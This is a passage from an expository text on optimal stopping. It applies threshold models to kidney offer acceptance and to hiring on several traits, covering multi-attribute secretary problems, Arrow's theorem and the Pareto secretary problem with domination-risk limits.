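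The score also cannot explain much of the later rise in discards, because its formula was the same for most of that period. In March 2021 OPTN replaced local allocation boundaries with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Mohan, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Discards as an Unintended Consequence of Recent Changes in United States* that this made dealings between transplant centres and the organisations that recover organs far more complex. The share of recovered kidneys that were not transplanted then rose to 25.8 per cent, according to Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues (2024), who examined delays in acceptance and less healthy donors as possible causes. Lentine, Smith and colleagues recorded a share of 29.3 per cent for 2024 in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*.

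### When to accept an offer

A team deciding on an offer has to compare the kidney with what the patient can expect from waiting. Israel David and Uri Yechiali treated this as a stopping problem in 1985. In their model, kidneys of varying value arrive at random times, a refused kidney is lost, and the search ends if the patient dies. The best policy is to accept any kidney above a threshold value. If the patient's risk of dying rises with time, the threshold falls or stays level.

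A small example shows what sets the threshold. Suppose the team wants the patient to get as many years as possible from a transplanted kidney, and the kidney on offer has a KDPI above 85 per cent. Each year, the patient stays alive and fit for surgery with probability s. If so, a better kidney, which would last b years, arrives with probability p. Otherwise the patient waits another year. Other high-KDPI offers can be left out, because a patient who should refuse this one should refuse them too. The value of waiting, W, must then satisfy

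$$W = s\,\bigl(pb + (1-p)W\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{spb}{1 - s(1-p)}$$

W is the patient's reservation value. The risk of dying on dialysis takes the place of a search fee. The expected lifetimes come from the *Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) Guide for Clinicians* by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN. Kidneys with a KDPI between 21 and 85 per cent last about 9 years, and those above 85 per cent last a little over 5.5 years. The probabilities below are invented.

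| Patient | s | p | b | Value of waiting | Kidney with KDPI above 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly healthy | 0.95 | 0.25 | 9 | 7.4 years | Decline |
| Frail | 0.80 | 0.25 | 9 | 4.5 years | Accept |
| Fairly healthy, better offers rare | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9 | 4.4 years | Accept |
| Can use only six years of any kidney | 0.95 | 0.25 | 6 | 5.0 years | Accept |

The kidney is the same in every row. A patient who could use all nine years and has a one-in-four chance of a better offer each year should accept the present kidney once the yearly risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant passes about 14 per cent. The chance of a better offer matters as much as the patient's health, and it varies between centres.

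HRSA cautions that the lifetimes overstate the difference between kidneys, because high-KDPI kidneys have tended to go to sicker patients. Correcting for this would raise the value of the kidney on offer relative to waiting, so more patients should accept it.

In the 2000s, Oguzhan Alagoz and colleagues applied similar models to livers, allowing the patient's health to change from day to day. US liver allocation puts the sickest patients first, so a patient who gets worse has more to lose by waiting but also receives better offers. The threshold for accepting a liver can therefore rise or fall as the patient gets sicker.

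At a July 2025 meeting summarised in OPTN (2025), the kidney committee noted that people who have waited longest for a kidney come near the top of more lists, and so may be less willing to take one that is hard to place. Years of dialysis may also make them less suited to such a kidney. The people offered it first therefore have the most reason to refuse it, and it may have spent many hours on ice by the time it is offered to someone who would accept. The committee considered offering these kidneys first to people who have waited less.

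### A kidney's quality and its value to a patient

The patients in the table could all agree that a KDPI of 50 is better than one of 90 and still disagree about whether to accept 90. A shared ranking still works in that case, because each patient only needs a different threshold. A single score is a more serious problem when patients should rank the kidneys differently. One patient may be a close tissue match for the healthy 60-year-old donor, and another for the diabetic 40-year-old. These two patients should prefer different kidneys, whatever the percentiles. A child needs a kidney for decades, but according to OPTN's guide, the formula is based only on adult recipients.

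*Rethinking High‐KDPI Kidneys*, a 2026 article, objects that the index describes the donor and omits the recipient's other illnesses and immune profile, as well as the time the kidney spends on ice. It argues that relying on the index alone encourages teams to refuse kidneys out of caution. A member of OPTN's committee described a surgeon who declined every higher-KDPI offer, even for much older patients.

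Studies of patients support the idea that a poor kidney can be a good choice. In 2005 Robert Merion and colleagues compared recipients of expanded-criteria kidneys with similar patients who waited for a standard kidney. The recipients' long-term risk of death was 17 per cent lower, but the operation itself is dangerous, so they took about three and a half years to catch up in total survival. Patients over 40 and patients with diabetes gained. In areas where the typical wait was longer than 1,350 days, the reduction in risk was 27 per cent, while in areas with shorter waits only diabetic patients gained.

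Allan Massie and colleagues repeated the comparison with the KDPI in 2014. They compared patients who took a high-KDPI kidney with patients who waited for a better one, which is the choice a team faces. Some of those who waited never received a kidney. Recipients were more likely to die at first, but their total survival matched that of the waiting patients after 7.7 months for a KDPI of 71 to 80, after 18 months for 81 to 90 and after 19.8 months for 91 to 100. In all three groups, more recipients than waiting patients were alive after five years. The advantage was largest for patients over 50 and for those at centres where the median wait was 33 months or more.

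These are the groups that the stopping model identifies: people for whom waiting is more dangerous and people who can expect fewer better offers. But the kidneys were not assigned at random. Teams choose patients who seem strong enough for a risky operation, and the researchers could adjust only for differences in the records. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the patients rather than the kidneys.

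The better choice between two kidneys also depends partly on when each one arrives, because time already spent on dialysis matters. In a 2023 study by Kadatz and colleagues, cited in the committee's papers, people who received a kidney with a KDPI of 86 to 100 per cent before starting dialysis had outcomes comparable to those of dialysis patients who received kidneys with a KDPI of 51 to 84 per cent.

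### The case for a crude score

OPTN uses the score because thousands of teams and patients need to compare the same offers. One committee member said that much of allocation depends on "a common measuring system". A donor-only score needs only eight facts, all recorded before the first offer. A score for each donor-patient pairing would need current information about every patient on the list, and its errors would be harder to notice.

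Adding information about the donor-recipient pairing improves predictions only slightly. Under the old formula, the c-statistic was 0.596 for the donor-only version and 0.601 for the full version, which included tissue matching and time on ice. This is good support for using the KDPI to predict how long a kidney will last. It is weaker evidence about whom the kidney would help, because neither version includes the patient's prospects on dialysis or the chance of another offer.

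In 2025, Potluri and colleagues proposed an index that combines donor and recipient traits. ConsultantLive reported that they thought it might help clinicians find the right kidney for a patient but might not change the overall discard rate.

In the current system, patients in the top fifth for expected survival after a transplant get priority for kidneys with a KDPI of 20 per cent or less. HRSA's *May 2025* (2025) update confirms that the survival score plays no part in allocating other kidneys. The committee considered matching the two scores across the whole range but kept to the top fifth, partly because it doubted that either score was accurate enough in the middle, and partly because patients with middling scores might have lost access to kidneys.

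Publishing the formula also let critics see the race coefficient, calculate its effect on a donor's percentile, and object to it. The index also allows comparisons between countries. *Disparities in Acceptance of Deceased Donor Kidneys* uses it to compare the United States and France between 2004 and 2014. American teams discarded about 18 per cent of recovered kidneys and French teams about 9 per cent, although the French accepted kidneys with worse scores. The researchers estimated that French teams would have used 62 per cent of the kidneys that American teams discarded. Without a common measure, surgeons could have attributed the higher American discard rate to worse kidneys.

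Problems arise when a team or a rule treats one cutoff as right for everyone. OPTN's guide advises against dividing kidneys into good and bad at any fixed KDPI, yet its policy has required patients to give special consent before they can receive offers above 85 per cent. At the committee's July 2025 meeting, members favoured replacing the consent requirement with education about how such kidneys compare with staying on dialysis, and wanted patients to be able to change their minds as their time on dialysis grew. By November, the committee's leaders had made the education project one of their two priorities (OPTN, 2025).

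## Hiring by ranks on several traits

Statisticians could build the kidney index because they could measure a few facts about each donor and knew how long earlier kidneys had lasted. Employers rarely have comparable data. After six interviews, a manager may be sure that the fourth candidate gave the best technical answers and the second got on best with the team, yet be unable to put a number on either. The classical secretary problem requires only a single ranking of the candidates seen so far, and several researchers have extended it to a separate ranking on each trait.

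### Points for final ranks

Rapoport, Murphy and Bearden (2006), in *A multi-attribute extension of the secretary problem*, keep the classical assumptions, except that the employer ranks the candidates seen so far on each trait separately and earns points for the hired person's final rank on each trait among all n candidates. The employer's payoff is the sum of these points. The classical problem is the case with one trait, 1 point for first place and 0 for any other.

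The employer has to estimate final ranks from present ones. If a candidate ranks r-th on a trait among the first j, the chance that they finish a-th among all n is

$$\frac{\binom{a-1}{r-1}\binom{n-a}{j-r}}{\binom{n}{j}}$$

For example, if there are four candidates and the second one seen beats the first, that candidate has a 1/2 chance of ranking first overall, a 1/3 chance of ranking second and a 1/6 chance of ranking third.

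The employer can find the best policy by working backwards. An employer who reaches the last candidate has to hire them, so reaching that candidate is worth the average number of points. At the second-to-last candidate, the employer hires if the expected points from doing so are higher than that average. This rule gives the value of reaching the second-to-last candidate, which is the threshold for hiring the candidate before, and so on back to the first.

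Suppose there are four candidates and two traits, skill and teamwork, and a candidate's rank on one trait carries no information about the other. On each trait, first place earns 12 points, second place 4, and third and fourth nothing. The chances above give these expected points per trait:

| | First so far | Second so far | Third so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second candidate | 7.33 | 0.67 | |
| Third candidate | 10 | 2 | 0 |

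- **Fourth candidate.** Each trait earns 4 points on average, so reaching this candidate is worth 8.
- **Third candidate.** Someone who leads on both traits is worth 20 points. Leading on one trait is worth 12 with second place on the other, and 10 with third place. Nobody without a lead is worth more than 4. The employer should therefore hire anyone who leads on at least one trait, which happens five times in nine. Reaching the third candidate is worth 10.67 on average.
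- **Second candidate.** Leading on both traits is worth 14.67, which beats 10.67, so the employer should hire. Leading on only one is worth 8, so the employer should go on. Reaching this candidate is worth 11.67.
- **First candidate.** This person leads on both traits by default but is worth only 8, so the employer should always go on.

The policy earns 11.67 points on average, against 8 for hiring at random.

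If skill matters more, the employer can give 18 and 6 points for the top two places on skill, and 6 and 2 on teamwork. This changes the decision at the second candidate. Someone who leads on skill but comes second on teamwork is worth 11.33, while waiting is worth 11, so the employer should hire. A candidate who leads on teamwork but comes second on skill is worth only 4.67.

The employer needs to observe only ranks, but the points are a cardinal score that somebody has to choose, and the rankings give no basis for choosing one points table over another. Suppose the third of four candidates is either first so far on skill and third on teamwork, or second so far on both. With 12 points for first place, 4 for second and none for lower places, the uneven candidate has an expected score of 10 and the even one 4. If the points fall in equal steps (3, 2, 1, 0), the two have the same expected score.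 If the employer wants only to avoid the bottom place, and gives 4 points for any rank except last, the even candidate has an expected score of 8 and the uneven one 5.

### Stopping too early

Rapoport, Murphy and Bearden ran two experiments in which participants earned money according to the final ranks of the applicant they chose. The traits carried equal payoffs in the first experiment and unequal payoffs in the second. In both, participants stopped sooner than they would have under the best policy, mainly by accepting applicants of middling relative quality.

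In the four-candidate example, the corresponding mistake is to hire a second candidate who leads on only one trait. Such a candidate turns up half the time, and hiring them yields 2.67 points less than waiting. An employer who always hired them would average 10.33 points instead of 11.67.

The same researchers found that participants stopped too early in two experiments with a single trait, where payoffs rose with the chosen applicant's final rank (Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy, 2006). When asked to estimate probabilities, participants overrated the early applicants and gave too little thought to those still to come. With several traits, people have more present ranks to misread in this way.

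Some early stopping may simply come from inconsistency. Suppose an employer knows the best policy for the four candidates but does the opposite one time in ten, at random. The best policy stops at position 3.08 on average, and this employer stops at 2.82. The errors go in both directions, but a mistaken hire ends the search at once, while a mistaken rejection can prolong it only until the fourth candidate. Stopping too early on average is therefore weak evidence of impatience by itself. The concentration of errors on middling applicants is harder to interpret, because those are also the closest decisions, where an inconsistent person would err most often.

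People sometimes search too long. Zwick and colleagues (2001), in *Consumer Search*, studied shoppers who looked through a known number of products with several traits and learned how each compared overall with those before it. The shoppers searched too little when looking was free and too much when it cost money. Bearden and Connolly, in *Multi-attribute sequential search*, charged people to see each of an option's two trait values. Participants stopped too early when they saw exact values and too late when they learned only whether a value was above or below a threshold they had set. The direction of the error depends on the cost and form of the information, so the two hiring experiments do not support a general rule that people settle too soon.

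### The smallest sum of ranks

In the 1980s Stephen Samuels and Bay Chotlos studied an employer who wants the lowest expected sum of final ranks, where rank 1 is best on each trait. This is the points model with equal steps. The jth of n candidates has an expected final rank on each trait equal to their present rank multiplied by (n + 1)/(j + 1), so the employer needs only the sum of their present ranks.

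With four candidates and two traits, a random hire has an expected rank sum of 5. The third candidate's expected final rank on each trait is 5/4 times their rank so far, so the employer should hire them if their ranks so far add up to 3 or less and is indifferent at 4. For the second candidate the multiplier is 5/3, so the employer should hire them only if they lead on both traits. This policy gives an average rank sum of 4.17.

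For a single trait, Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels showed in 1964 that the best policy achieves an average rank of less than 4, however many candidates there are. No policy can achieve a similar result for two unrelated traits, because a candidate near the top on both may not exist. Among 100 candidates, 45 pairs of ranks add up to 10 or less, and each pair has a one-in-100 chance of belonging to somebody. The expected number of candidates with a sum of 10 or less is therefore 0.45, and nearly two searches in three have none. Even an employer who could see all 100 before choosing would usually have to accept a sum above 10.

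### Best on at least one trait

In *A multicriterial problem on optimal stoppage of the selection process*, Gnedin (1981) gave the employer the more modest aim of hiring someone who is the best of all applicants on at least one trait. When two traits are unrelated, different applicants are usually best on each, so two applicants usually qualify.

For a long list, the chance of success takes one step to work out. Suppose the employer passes over a share x of the candidates and then hires the first one who leads on either trait. The employer is still looking at a later point t only if the leaders on both traits so far were in the first batch, which has probability (x/t)². New leaders appear at a rate of 2/t, because there are two traits, and a leader at t stays best with probability t. Multiplying these and adding up from x to 1 gives

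$$\int_x^1 \frac{x^2}{t^2}\cdot\frac{2}{t}\cdot t\,dt = 2x(1-x)$$

This probability is largest at x = 1/2, so the employer should let the first half of the candidates go by. The employer then succeeds half the time, compared with 37 per cent of the time for a single trait.

Ferguson's *Best-Choice Problems with Dependent Criteria* gives the exact rule for shorter lists. For a period before the halfway point, the employer should hire only someone who leads on both traits, since that person could turn out to be the best on either one. For long lists, this period starts after about 29 per cent of the candidates. With ten candidates, the employer rejects the first three, hires the fourth or fifth only if they lead on both traits, and from the sixth onwards hires anyone who leads on either. This succeeds 56.5 per cent of the time, against 39.9 per cent for the classical problem with ten candidates.

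With four candidates, the rule is the same as the one for 12 and 4 points, and it succeeds 66 per cent of the time. It differs from the rank-sum rule when the third candidate is the best so far on one trait and the worst so far on the other. The rank-sum employer is indifferent between hiring and rejecting this person. Gnedin's employer should hire them, because they have a 3/4 chance of remaining the best on the trait they lead, while the last candidate has a 7/16 chance of being the best on at least one trait.

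Gnedin's aim is easier partly because it ignores so much. The person hired for being best on skill may be the worst of all on teamwork, and this counts as a full success. It also gets easier as the employer lists more traits. *A new method for computing asymptotic results in optimal stopping problems* (2022) treats a version with m unrelated traits, in which the employer must also name the trait on which the person hired is best. For long lists, both the share to pass over and the chance of success come to

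$$m^{-1/(m-1)}$$

The success rate is 50 per cent for two traits, 58 per cent for three and 77 per cent for ten. An employer could therefore raise it by adding trivial traits to the list, without hiring anyone better.

At the other extreme, the employer may insist on someone who is best on every trait. With two unrelated traits and 100 candidates, such a person exists only one time in a hundred. Ferguson shows that with n candidates, the employer should pass over roughly the first √n (nine when n is 100), then hire the next one who is better than everyone before them on both traits. With 100 candidates, this policy succeeds in 0.84 per cent of searches, or about 84 per cent of those that contain such a person.

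### Related traits

In real hiring, traits are usually related. If the candidates had the same ranking on skill and teamwork, Gnedin's problem would be the classical one, and the chance of success would fall to 37 per cent. If the two rankings were opposite, the employer would succeed by hiring either the best or the worst candidate on skill. Ferguson proves that the chance of success then approaches 1/2 as the list grows, just as it does for unrelated traits. He gets the same limit for every intermediate case in which only finitely many candidates would be the best so far on both traits when they appeared, however long the list.

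These results assume that one candidate's present ranks carry no information about the next candidate's. Ferguson warns that this can fail when the ranks come from related trait values. In his example, most candidates are weaker on one trait by exactly as much as they are stronger on the other, but a few exceptional ones are equally strong on both. Ordinary candidates never beat each other on both traits, so if the second candidate beats the first on both, the second must be exceptional. If exceptional candidates are rare enough, the employer should then hire the second at once, although this would be far too early under the usual rule. The employer also has to remember which candidates led on which traits, and when. Ferguson concludes that such problems look very difficult to solve in general.

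### Traits that only need to be good enough

Chun (2015), in *Multi-attribute sequential decision problem with optimizing and satisficing attributes*, separates one major trait, which the chooser wants to be as good as possible, from minor traits that only have to reach a set level. A firm choosing a supplier might look for the lowest price among those with acceptable quality and delivery times. Chun works out the best policy for options that arrive one per period and for options that arrive at random times.

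Suppose one candidate in five meets the employer's standard for reliability, reliability is unrelated to skill, and the employer wants the most skilled of the reliable candidates. The employer can disregard everyone else, and the reliable candidates are scattered at random through the list. In a long search, the employer should therefore still pass over the first 37 per cent of the list, then hire the first reliable candidate who is more skilled than every earlier reliable one. The chance of success also stays at about 37 per cent.

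The reliability standard lowers the expected skill of the best eligible candidate. Of 100 candidates, about 20 will be reliable enough, and the most skilled of those 20 is on average at about the 95th percentile for skill. If the employer adds another unrelated standard that one in five can meet, about four candidates remain, and the most skilled of them is on average at only the 80th percentile. A candidate who narrowly misses one standard is excluded, however large their lead in skill.

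This approach requires an absolute standard for each minor trait, because ranking six applicants by reliability doesn't show which of them, if any, are reliable enough. For the major trait, the employer needs only ranks. The employer never has to decide how much reliability makes up for a given lack of skill.

### When newcomers reverse a sum of ranks

When candidates are compared by adding their ranks on each trait, the order of two candidates can depend on who else applied, even though the method seems to treat the traits equally. Suppose X is ahead of Y on skill, and Y is ahead of X on teamwork and reliability. If only these two apply, X's ranks add up to 5 and Y's to 4, so Y is ahead because the lower total is better. Now suppose V and W also apply, and both fall between X and Y on skill and below both of them on the other traits. Y's total rises to 6 while X's stays at 5, so X is now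 ahead of Y.

| Candidate | Skill | Teamwork | Reliability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| V | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| W | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Now X is ahead. Nobody would hire V or W, since X is better than both on every trait, yet whether they apply determines which of X and Y ranks higher. If they withdraw, Y is ahead again. In a search without recall, an employer who hired Y immediately would find at the end that X had been the better choice by the same measure.

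This is the same kind of failure as the reversals caused by a moving ideal, but it is partly defensible. V and W are evidence that many people in the market have more skill than Y and less than X, so Y's shortfall on skill is larger than a difference of one place suggested. With hundreds of candidates, a rank divided by the number of candidates is close to a percentile of the whole market, and a few extra applicants hardly change it. An employer could also compare everyone with a fixed reference group, as the kidney index does with one year's donors. Each candidate's score would then depend only on that candidate, but the employer would need a way to rank candidates against that group, such as a test that earlier applicants also took. Like the kidney percentile, the score would still not show how large the gaps between candidates are.

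### Arrow's theorem with traits as voters

Changing the points for each rank would not solve the problem, and a theorem about elections explains why. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule can turn the rankings of individual voters into one overall ranking. If each trait takes the place of a voter, his conditions become:

- **Any rankings.** For every possible combination of rankings on the traits, the rule gives a complete and transitive overall ranking.
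- **Unanimity.** If X is above Y on every trait, X is above Y overall.
- **Independence.** The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each trait orders X and Y.
- **No dictator.** There is no trait whose preference between any two candidates always prevails, whatever the other traits.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three candidates and a finite number of traits, no rule meets all of these conditions.

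The proof is short if the rule must also treat the traits alike and the candidates alike. Take three traits that rank X, Y and Z in a cycle, as in the earlier example of majority voting among flats:

| Place | Skill | Teamwork | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

The traits split two to one on every pair of candidates. By independence, the rule can use only the split on a pair to rank that pair. Since it also treats all traits alike and all candidates alike, it must decide all three pairs in the same way. If two traits outweigh one, the ranking is circular, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. If one trait outweighs two, each of these rankings is reversed and the result is still circular.

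The only remaining possibility is that a split of two to one always produces a tie. But suppose that skill ranks the candidates Z, X, Y, while teamwork and reliability both rank them X, Y, Z. Z then ties with both X and Y, so X and Y must tie. Yet X is above Y on every trait, so unanimity puts X ahead. Arrow's general theorem also covers rules that treat the traits unequally. Such a rule can meet the other conditions only if one trait dictates the overall ranking.

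Every method that uses only ranks therefore breaks at least one condition. Rank sums break independence, as in the example of V and W, and majority voting can produce circles. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Ranking by skill and using the other traits only to break ties makes skill a dictator. An employer could require the rule to work only for some combinations of rankings. For example, majority voting never produces a circle if the number of traits is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked along one line. But there is little reason to expect the rankings by skill, teamwork and reliability to fit that pattern.

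Despite the theorem, an employer in the points model can still calculate a best policy for when to hire by working backwards, because the number of candidates is fixed and the points depend on the final ranks. In the experiments, participants earned the points, so the ranks were not a stand-in for anything else. For most employers, ranks are only a stand-in for how good the candidates are, so a policy that maximises points can favour a candidate because of who else applied.

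Trait values on a common scale escape the theorem because they contain information that rankings leave out. Suppose the three candidates have these marks out of ten, which produce exactly the cycle above:

| Candidate | Skill | Teamwork | Reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Y | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Z | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 |

Adding the marks puts Y first, X second and Z third. This ranking has no circle and no dictator, and a candidate who is better on every trait always has a higher total. Adding marks still breaks Arrow's independence condition, which allows the rule to use only the order of X and Y on each trait when comparing them. But it meets the more reasonable requirement that the other candidates should make no difference, because the comparison of X and Y depends only on their own marks.

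Marks that are meaningful only within each trait are not enough. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each voter's scale measures the sizes of gaps but gaps on different scales can't be compared. Tripling all the skill marks keeps the relative gaps in skill the same but changes the totals to 36 for X, 34 for Y and 21 for Z, so X overtakes Y. The employer has no reason to prefer either set of totals without a judgment of how much teamwork an extra mark of skill is worth.

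## Hiring without a score: the Pareto secretary problem

An employer who cannot say how much teamwork makes up for a lack of skill can still see when one candidate dominates another. In the Pareto secretary problem, the employer succeeds by hiring any candidate whom no other candidate dominates, including those not yet interviewed. The other assumptions are those of the classical problem.

More candidates are acceptable when the aim is to hire someone undominated than when it is to hire the best on at least one trait. The most skilled candidate is undominated, and so is the second most skilled if they are better at teamwork. The expected number of undominated candidates, M, determines how hard the search is.

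With two unrelated traits, M is easy to find. Line the candidates up from most to least skilled. The jth person in the line is undominated if they are better at teamwork than all j − 1 people ahead of them, which has probability 1/j. Adding up over the line gives

$$M = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

This is about 2.9 for ten candidates, 5.2 for 100, 7.5 for 1,000 and 14.4 for a million. M grows without limit, but very slowly.

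### Passing over most of the list

For a single trait, the chance of hiring the best person stays near 37 per cent however long the list is, or 58 per cent if the employer sees marks from a known distribution. Gnedin (1983), in *Effective stoppage on a pareto-optimal version*, studied threshold rules for the Pareto aim and found that with two unrelated traits the chance of success can approach 100 per cent as the list grows. The employer only has to pass over a fixed number of candidates and then hire the first one whom no earlier candidate dominates.

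To see why, suppose the employer passes over a share x of a long list. The probability that the jth candidate is undominated among the first j is the expected number of undominated people at that point divided by j. The probability that the same candidate is undominated in the full list is M/n. Because M grows so slowly, the two expected numbers are almost equal, so a candidate who is undominated so far stays undominated with a probability of about j/n. With only one trait, the best candidate so far also stays the best with probability j/n.

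The results differ because the next acceptable candidate appears sooner with two traits than with one. With one trait, an employer who passes over half the list has an even chance of never seeing anyone better. With two, new undominated candidates arrive M times as often, so on a long enough list the employer almost always finds one soon after the cutoff. That candidate stays undominated with a probability of about x, the fraction of the list passed over. Passing over half the list therefore succeeds about half the time, and passing over 90 per cent succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

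This works only if the list is very long. In a list of 1,000 candidates, on average only about 0.8 of the last 100 are undominated when they appear, so an employer who waited until then would often hire nobody.

Cristi and colleagues worked out the best cutoff. If the employer leaves a share y of the list to choose from, the chance of finding nobody acceptable is roughly e^(−My), and the chance that a later candidate dominates the person hired is roughly y. The sum of these chances is smallest when y is (ln M)/M, and on a very long list the chance of failure is then also about (ln M)/M. For 1,000 candidates, this suggests passing over about the first 730, twice as many as in the classical problem.

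### Domination risk

A fixed cutoff treats all undominated candidates alike, although some are much safer to hire than others. Cristi and colleagues measure how safe a candidate is by their domination risk, the probability that one new candidate would dominate them. If skill and teamwork are independent, this risk is the share of people who are more skilled multiplied by the share who are better at teamwork.

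For example, a candidate in the top 10 per cent on both traits has a risk of 1 per cent. Another, in the top 0.5 per cent on skill but exactly average at teamwork, has a risk of 0.25 per cent. If neither is dominated so far and 200 people are still to come, the first has a 13 per cent chance of staying undominated and the second 61 per cent.

The employer has thus reduced the two traits to one number after all, and that number respects dominance, since a candidate who dominates another has the lower risk. But it measures how rare it is for another candidate to dominate this one, and doesn't account for what the job needs. The skilled candidate with average teamwork gets the better number even if the job is mostly teamwork.

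An employer who never hires a candidate dominated by an earlier one can still fail by hiring nobody or by hiring someone whom a later candidate dominates. A stricter limit on risk makes hiring nobody more likely and hiring someone who is later dominated less likely.

With only four candidates and two unrelated traits, the employer can find the best policy by working backwards. The employer should hire the third candidate if nobody earlier dominates them, because they have at least a 75 per cent chance of staying undominated, while waiting for the fourth succeeds at most 62.5 per cent of the time. The employer should hire the second candidate only if they dominate the first, in which case hiring succeeds 81 per cent of the time and waiting succeeds 67 per cent of the time. If neither dominates the other, hiring the second succeeds 64 per cent of the time and waiting succeeds 74 per cent of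 the time. The employer should never hire the first. This policy succeeds in 74 per cent of searches, compared with 66 per cent when the aim is to hire the best candidate on at least one trait.

The value of waiting depends on how many candidates are left and on how the earlier ones compare with one another, so calculating it exactly is impractical for a long list.

### A limit that rises as time runs out

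Cristi and colleagues found a simpler rule that does as well as the best policy on very long lists. The employer hires the first candidate who is undominated so far and whose risk is below a limit, and the limit rises as fewer people remain. For 1,000 candidates and two unrelated traits, their formula gives these limits:

| Candidates still to come | Highest acceptable risk | Equivalent for someone equally good on both traits |
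|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.034% | Top 1.9% on each |
| 700 | 0.052% | Top 2.3% on each |
| 500 | 0.093% | Top 3.0% on each |
| 300 | 0.23% | Top 4.8% on each |
| 100 | 1.8% | Top 13% on each |

The rule gradually becomes less strict as the search goes on. Early on, the employer hires only someone exceptional. With 300 people left, most of those undominated among the first 700 meet the limit, and with 100 left, nearly all undominated people do.

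A rough calculation gives its failure rate. On a long list, a new candidate has a risk below a small limit u with probability about Mu, and the average risk of such candidates is about u/2. Hiring one of them with m people still to come therefore fails about mu/2 of the time. Let S be the chance that the employer is still searching at that point, and let f = SMu be the chance that the search ends there. That interview adds

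$$f \times \frac{mu}{2} = \frac{m f^2}{2MS}$$

to the total chance of failure. Since f is the amount by which S falls, f²/S is about four times the square of the fall in √S. The total is therefore 2/M times the sum of m × (fall in √S)² over all interviews.

Over the whole search √S has to fall from 1 to nearly 0. The sum is smallest when each fall is proportional to 1/m, so that the employer takes fewer chances while many people are still to come. The smallest sum is 1 divided by the total of 1/m. The employer cannot rely on the last n/M interviews, which contain only about one new undominated candidate on average. The total of 1/m therefore runs from n/M to n, which comes to about ln M, and the chance of failure is

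$$\frac{2}{M \ln M}$$

Cristi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of unrelated traits, no rule can do better than this to leading order. The rising limit's chance of failure is lower than that of the best fixed cutoff by a factor of about (ln M)²/2.

The formula describes the limit as the list grows, and it can be badly wrong for short lists. With four candidates, M is about 2.08 and the formula gives a failure probability of 131 per cent, while the true figure is 26 per cent. For 1,000 candidates it gives 13 per cent, which is not a reliable estimate either, because M is still only 7.5 and the terms the formula leaves out may be as large as the one it keeps.

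### Why ranks are enough

The employer can estimate a candidate's risk from ranks, without knowing the distribution of each trait. In the version that Cristi and colleagues analyse, the employer passes over the first half of the list and uses those people as a sample. If 15 of the 500 people in the sample are more skilled than a later candidate and 10 are better at teamwork, the estimated shares are 3 and 2 per cent, and the estimated risk is 0.06 per cent. The published rule uses slightly higher shares to avoid underestimating the risk.

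To leading order, this rule fails no more often than the best rule for an employer who sees every mark and knows the distributions. With one trait, seeing only ranks remains a disadvantage however long the list is. The best of 1,000 people is typically in the top 0.1 per cent, and a sample of 500 contains too few people at that level to show where it begins. With two traits, most undominated candidates are less extreme on each. Someone in the top 3 per cent on both has a risk of about one in 1,000, and for each trait a sample of 500 contains about 15 people who are better, enough for a fair estimate.

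Giving up the first half of the list also loses little as M grows, because the strict early limits make a hire there increasingly unlikely. On a list of 1,000, the loss could still be noticeable.

Cristi and colleagues also prove that the best guarantee from marks is the same as the best guarantee from ranks when the employer knows how rankings on the traits tend to go together but not how the marks for each trait are distributed. Stretching each scale can make the marks useless as a guide without changing any ranking.

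### When the traits are related

The figures so far assume that skill and teamwork are unrelated. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) shows that when the traits are related, the expected number of undominated candidates can be anything from 1 to the total number of candidates.

Moderate relationships do not change the basic result. If the marks on the two traits follow normal distributions with a fixed correlation ρ, strictly between −1 and 1, the failure rate is still 2/(M ln M), and the correlation matters only because it changes M. For a long list, M is about a × ln n, where

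$$a = 1 - \frac{\rho \arccos \rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

With no correlation, a is 1. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.40 and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 2.2. When skilled people tend to be good at teamwork too, there are fewer acceptable candidates and the search is harder.

Cristi and colleagues also construct a case in which the second trait gives no advantage. Half the candidates belong to a bottom tier, with marks between 0 and 1/2 on both traits. A sixth belong to the next tier, with marks between 1/2 and 2/3, a twelfth to the one above, and so on without end. Everyone in a higher tier dominates everyone in a lower one. The highest occupied tier almost always has just one person, since the chance of two or more is at most 4/(n + 1), or 0.4 per cent for 1,000 candidates. That person is the only undominated candidate, so the employer is again looking for a single best person.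 Even an employer who knows the whole distribution succeeds only about 58 per cent of the time on a long list.

The employer could not recognize this case by looking at either trait alone, because the marks on each are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But no smooth joint distribution that the employer knows can be worse than this one, because the employer can always ignore every trait but one and look for the person who is best on that.

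If two of the traits are perfectly opposed, every candidate is undominated. Suppose an employer wants experience at low pay, but more experienced candidates always ask for more. Of any two candidates, one is then more experienced and the other asks for less pay, so neither dominates the other, however much they differ in skill or reliability. Hiring the first candidate always counts as a success, so success doesn't show that the employer chose well.

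Less extreme trade-offs have a similar but smaller effect. Fill and Sun cite a result for candidates spread evenly over a triangle of marks, where a high mark on one trait limits the mark on the other. M is then about 1.77√n, or 56 for 1,000 candidates instead of 7.5.

### Candidates who cannot all be compared

An employer may be able to compare some candidates without a list of traits. A committee might agree that P is better than Q but be unable to rank either against R. Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking but the rankings that exist never contradict one another. Researchers in Moscow extended best-choice problems in this direction. *Choice theory and optimal stoppage on the best object* (Berezovskiy and Gnedin, 1981) allowed arbitrary preference structures, and *On the probability of stoppage on a non-dominated options* (Baryshnikov, Berezovskiy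 and Gnedin, 1984) considered partially ordered options that arrive at random times.

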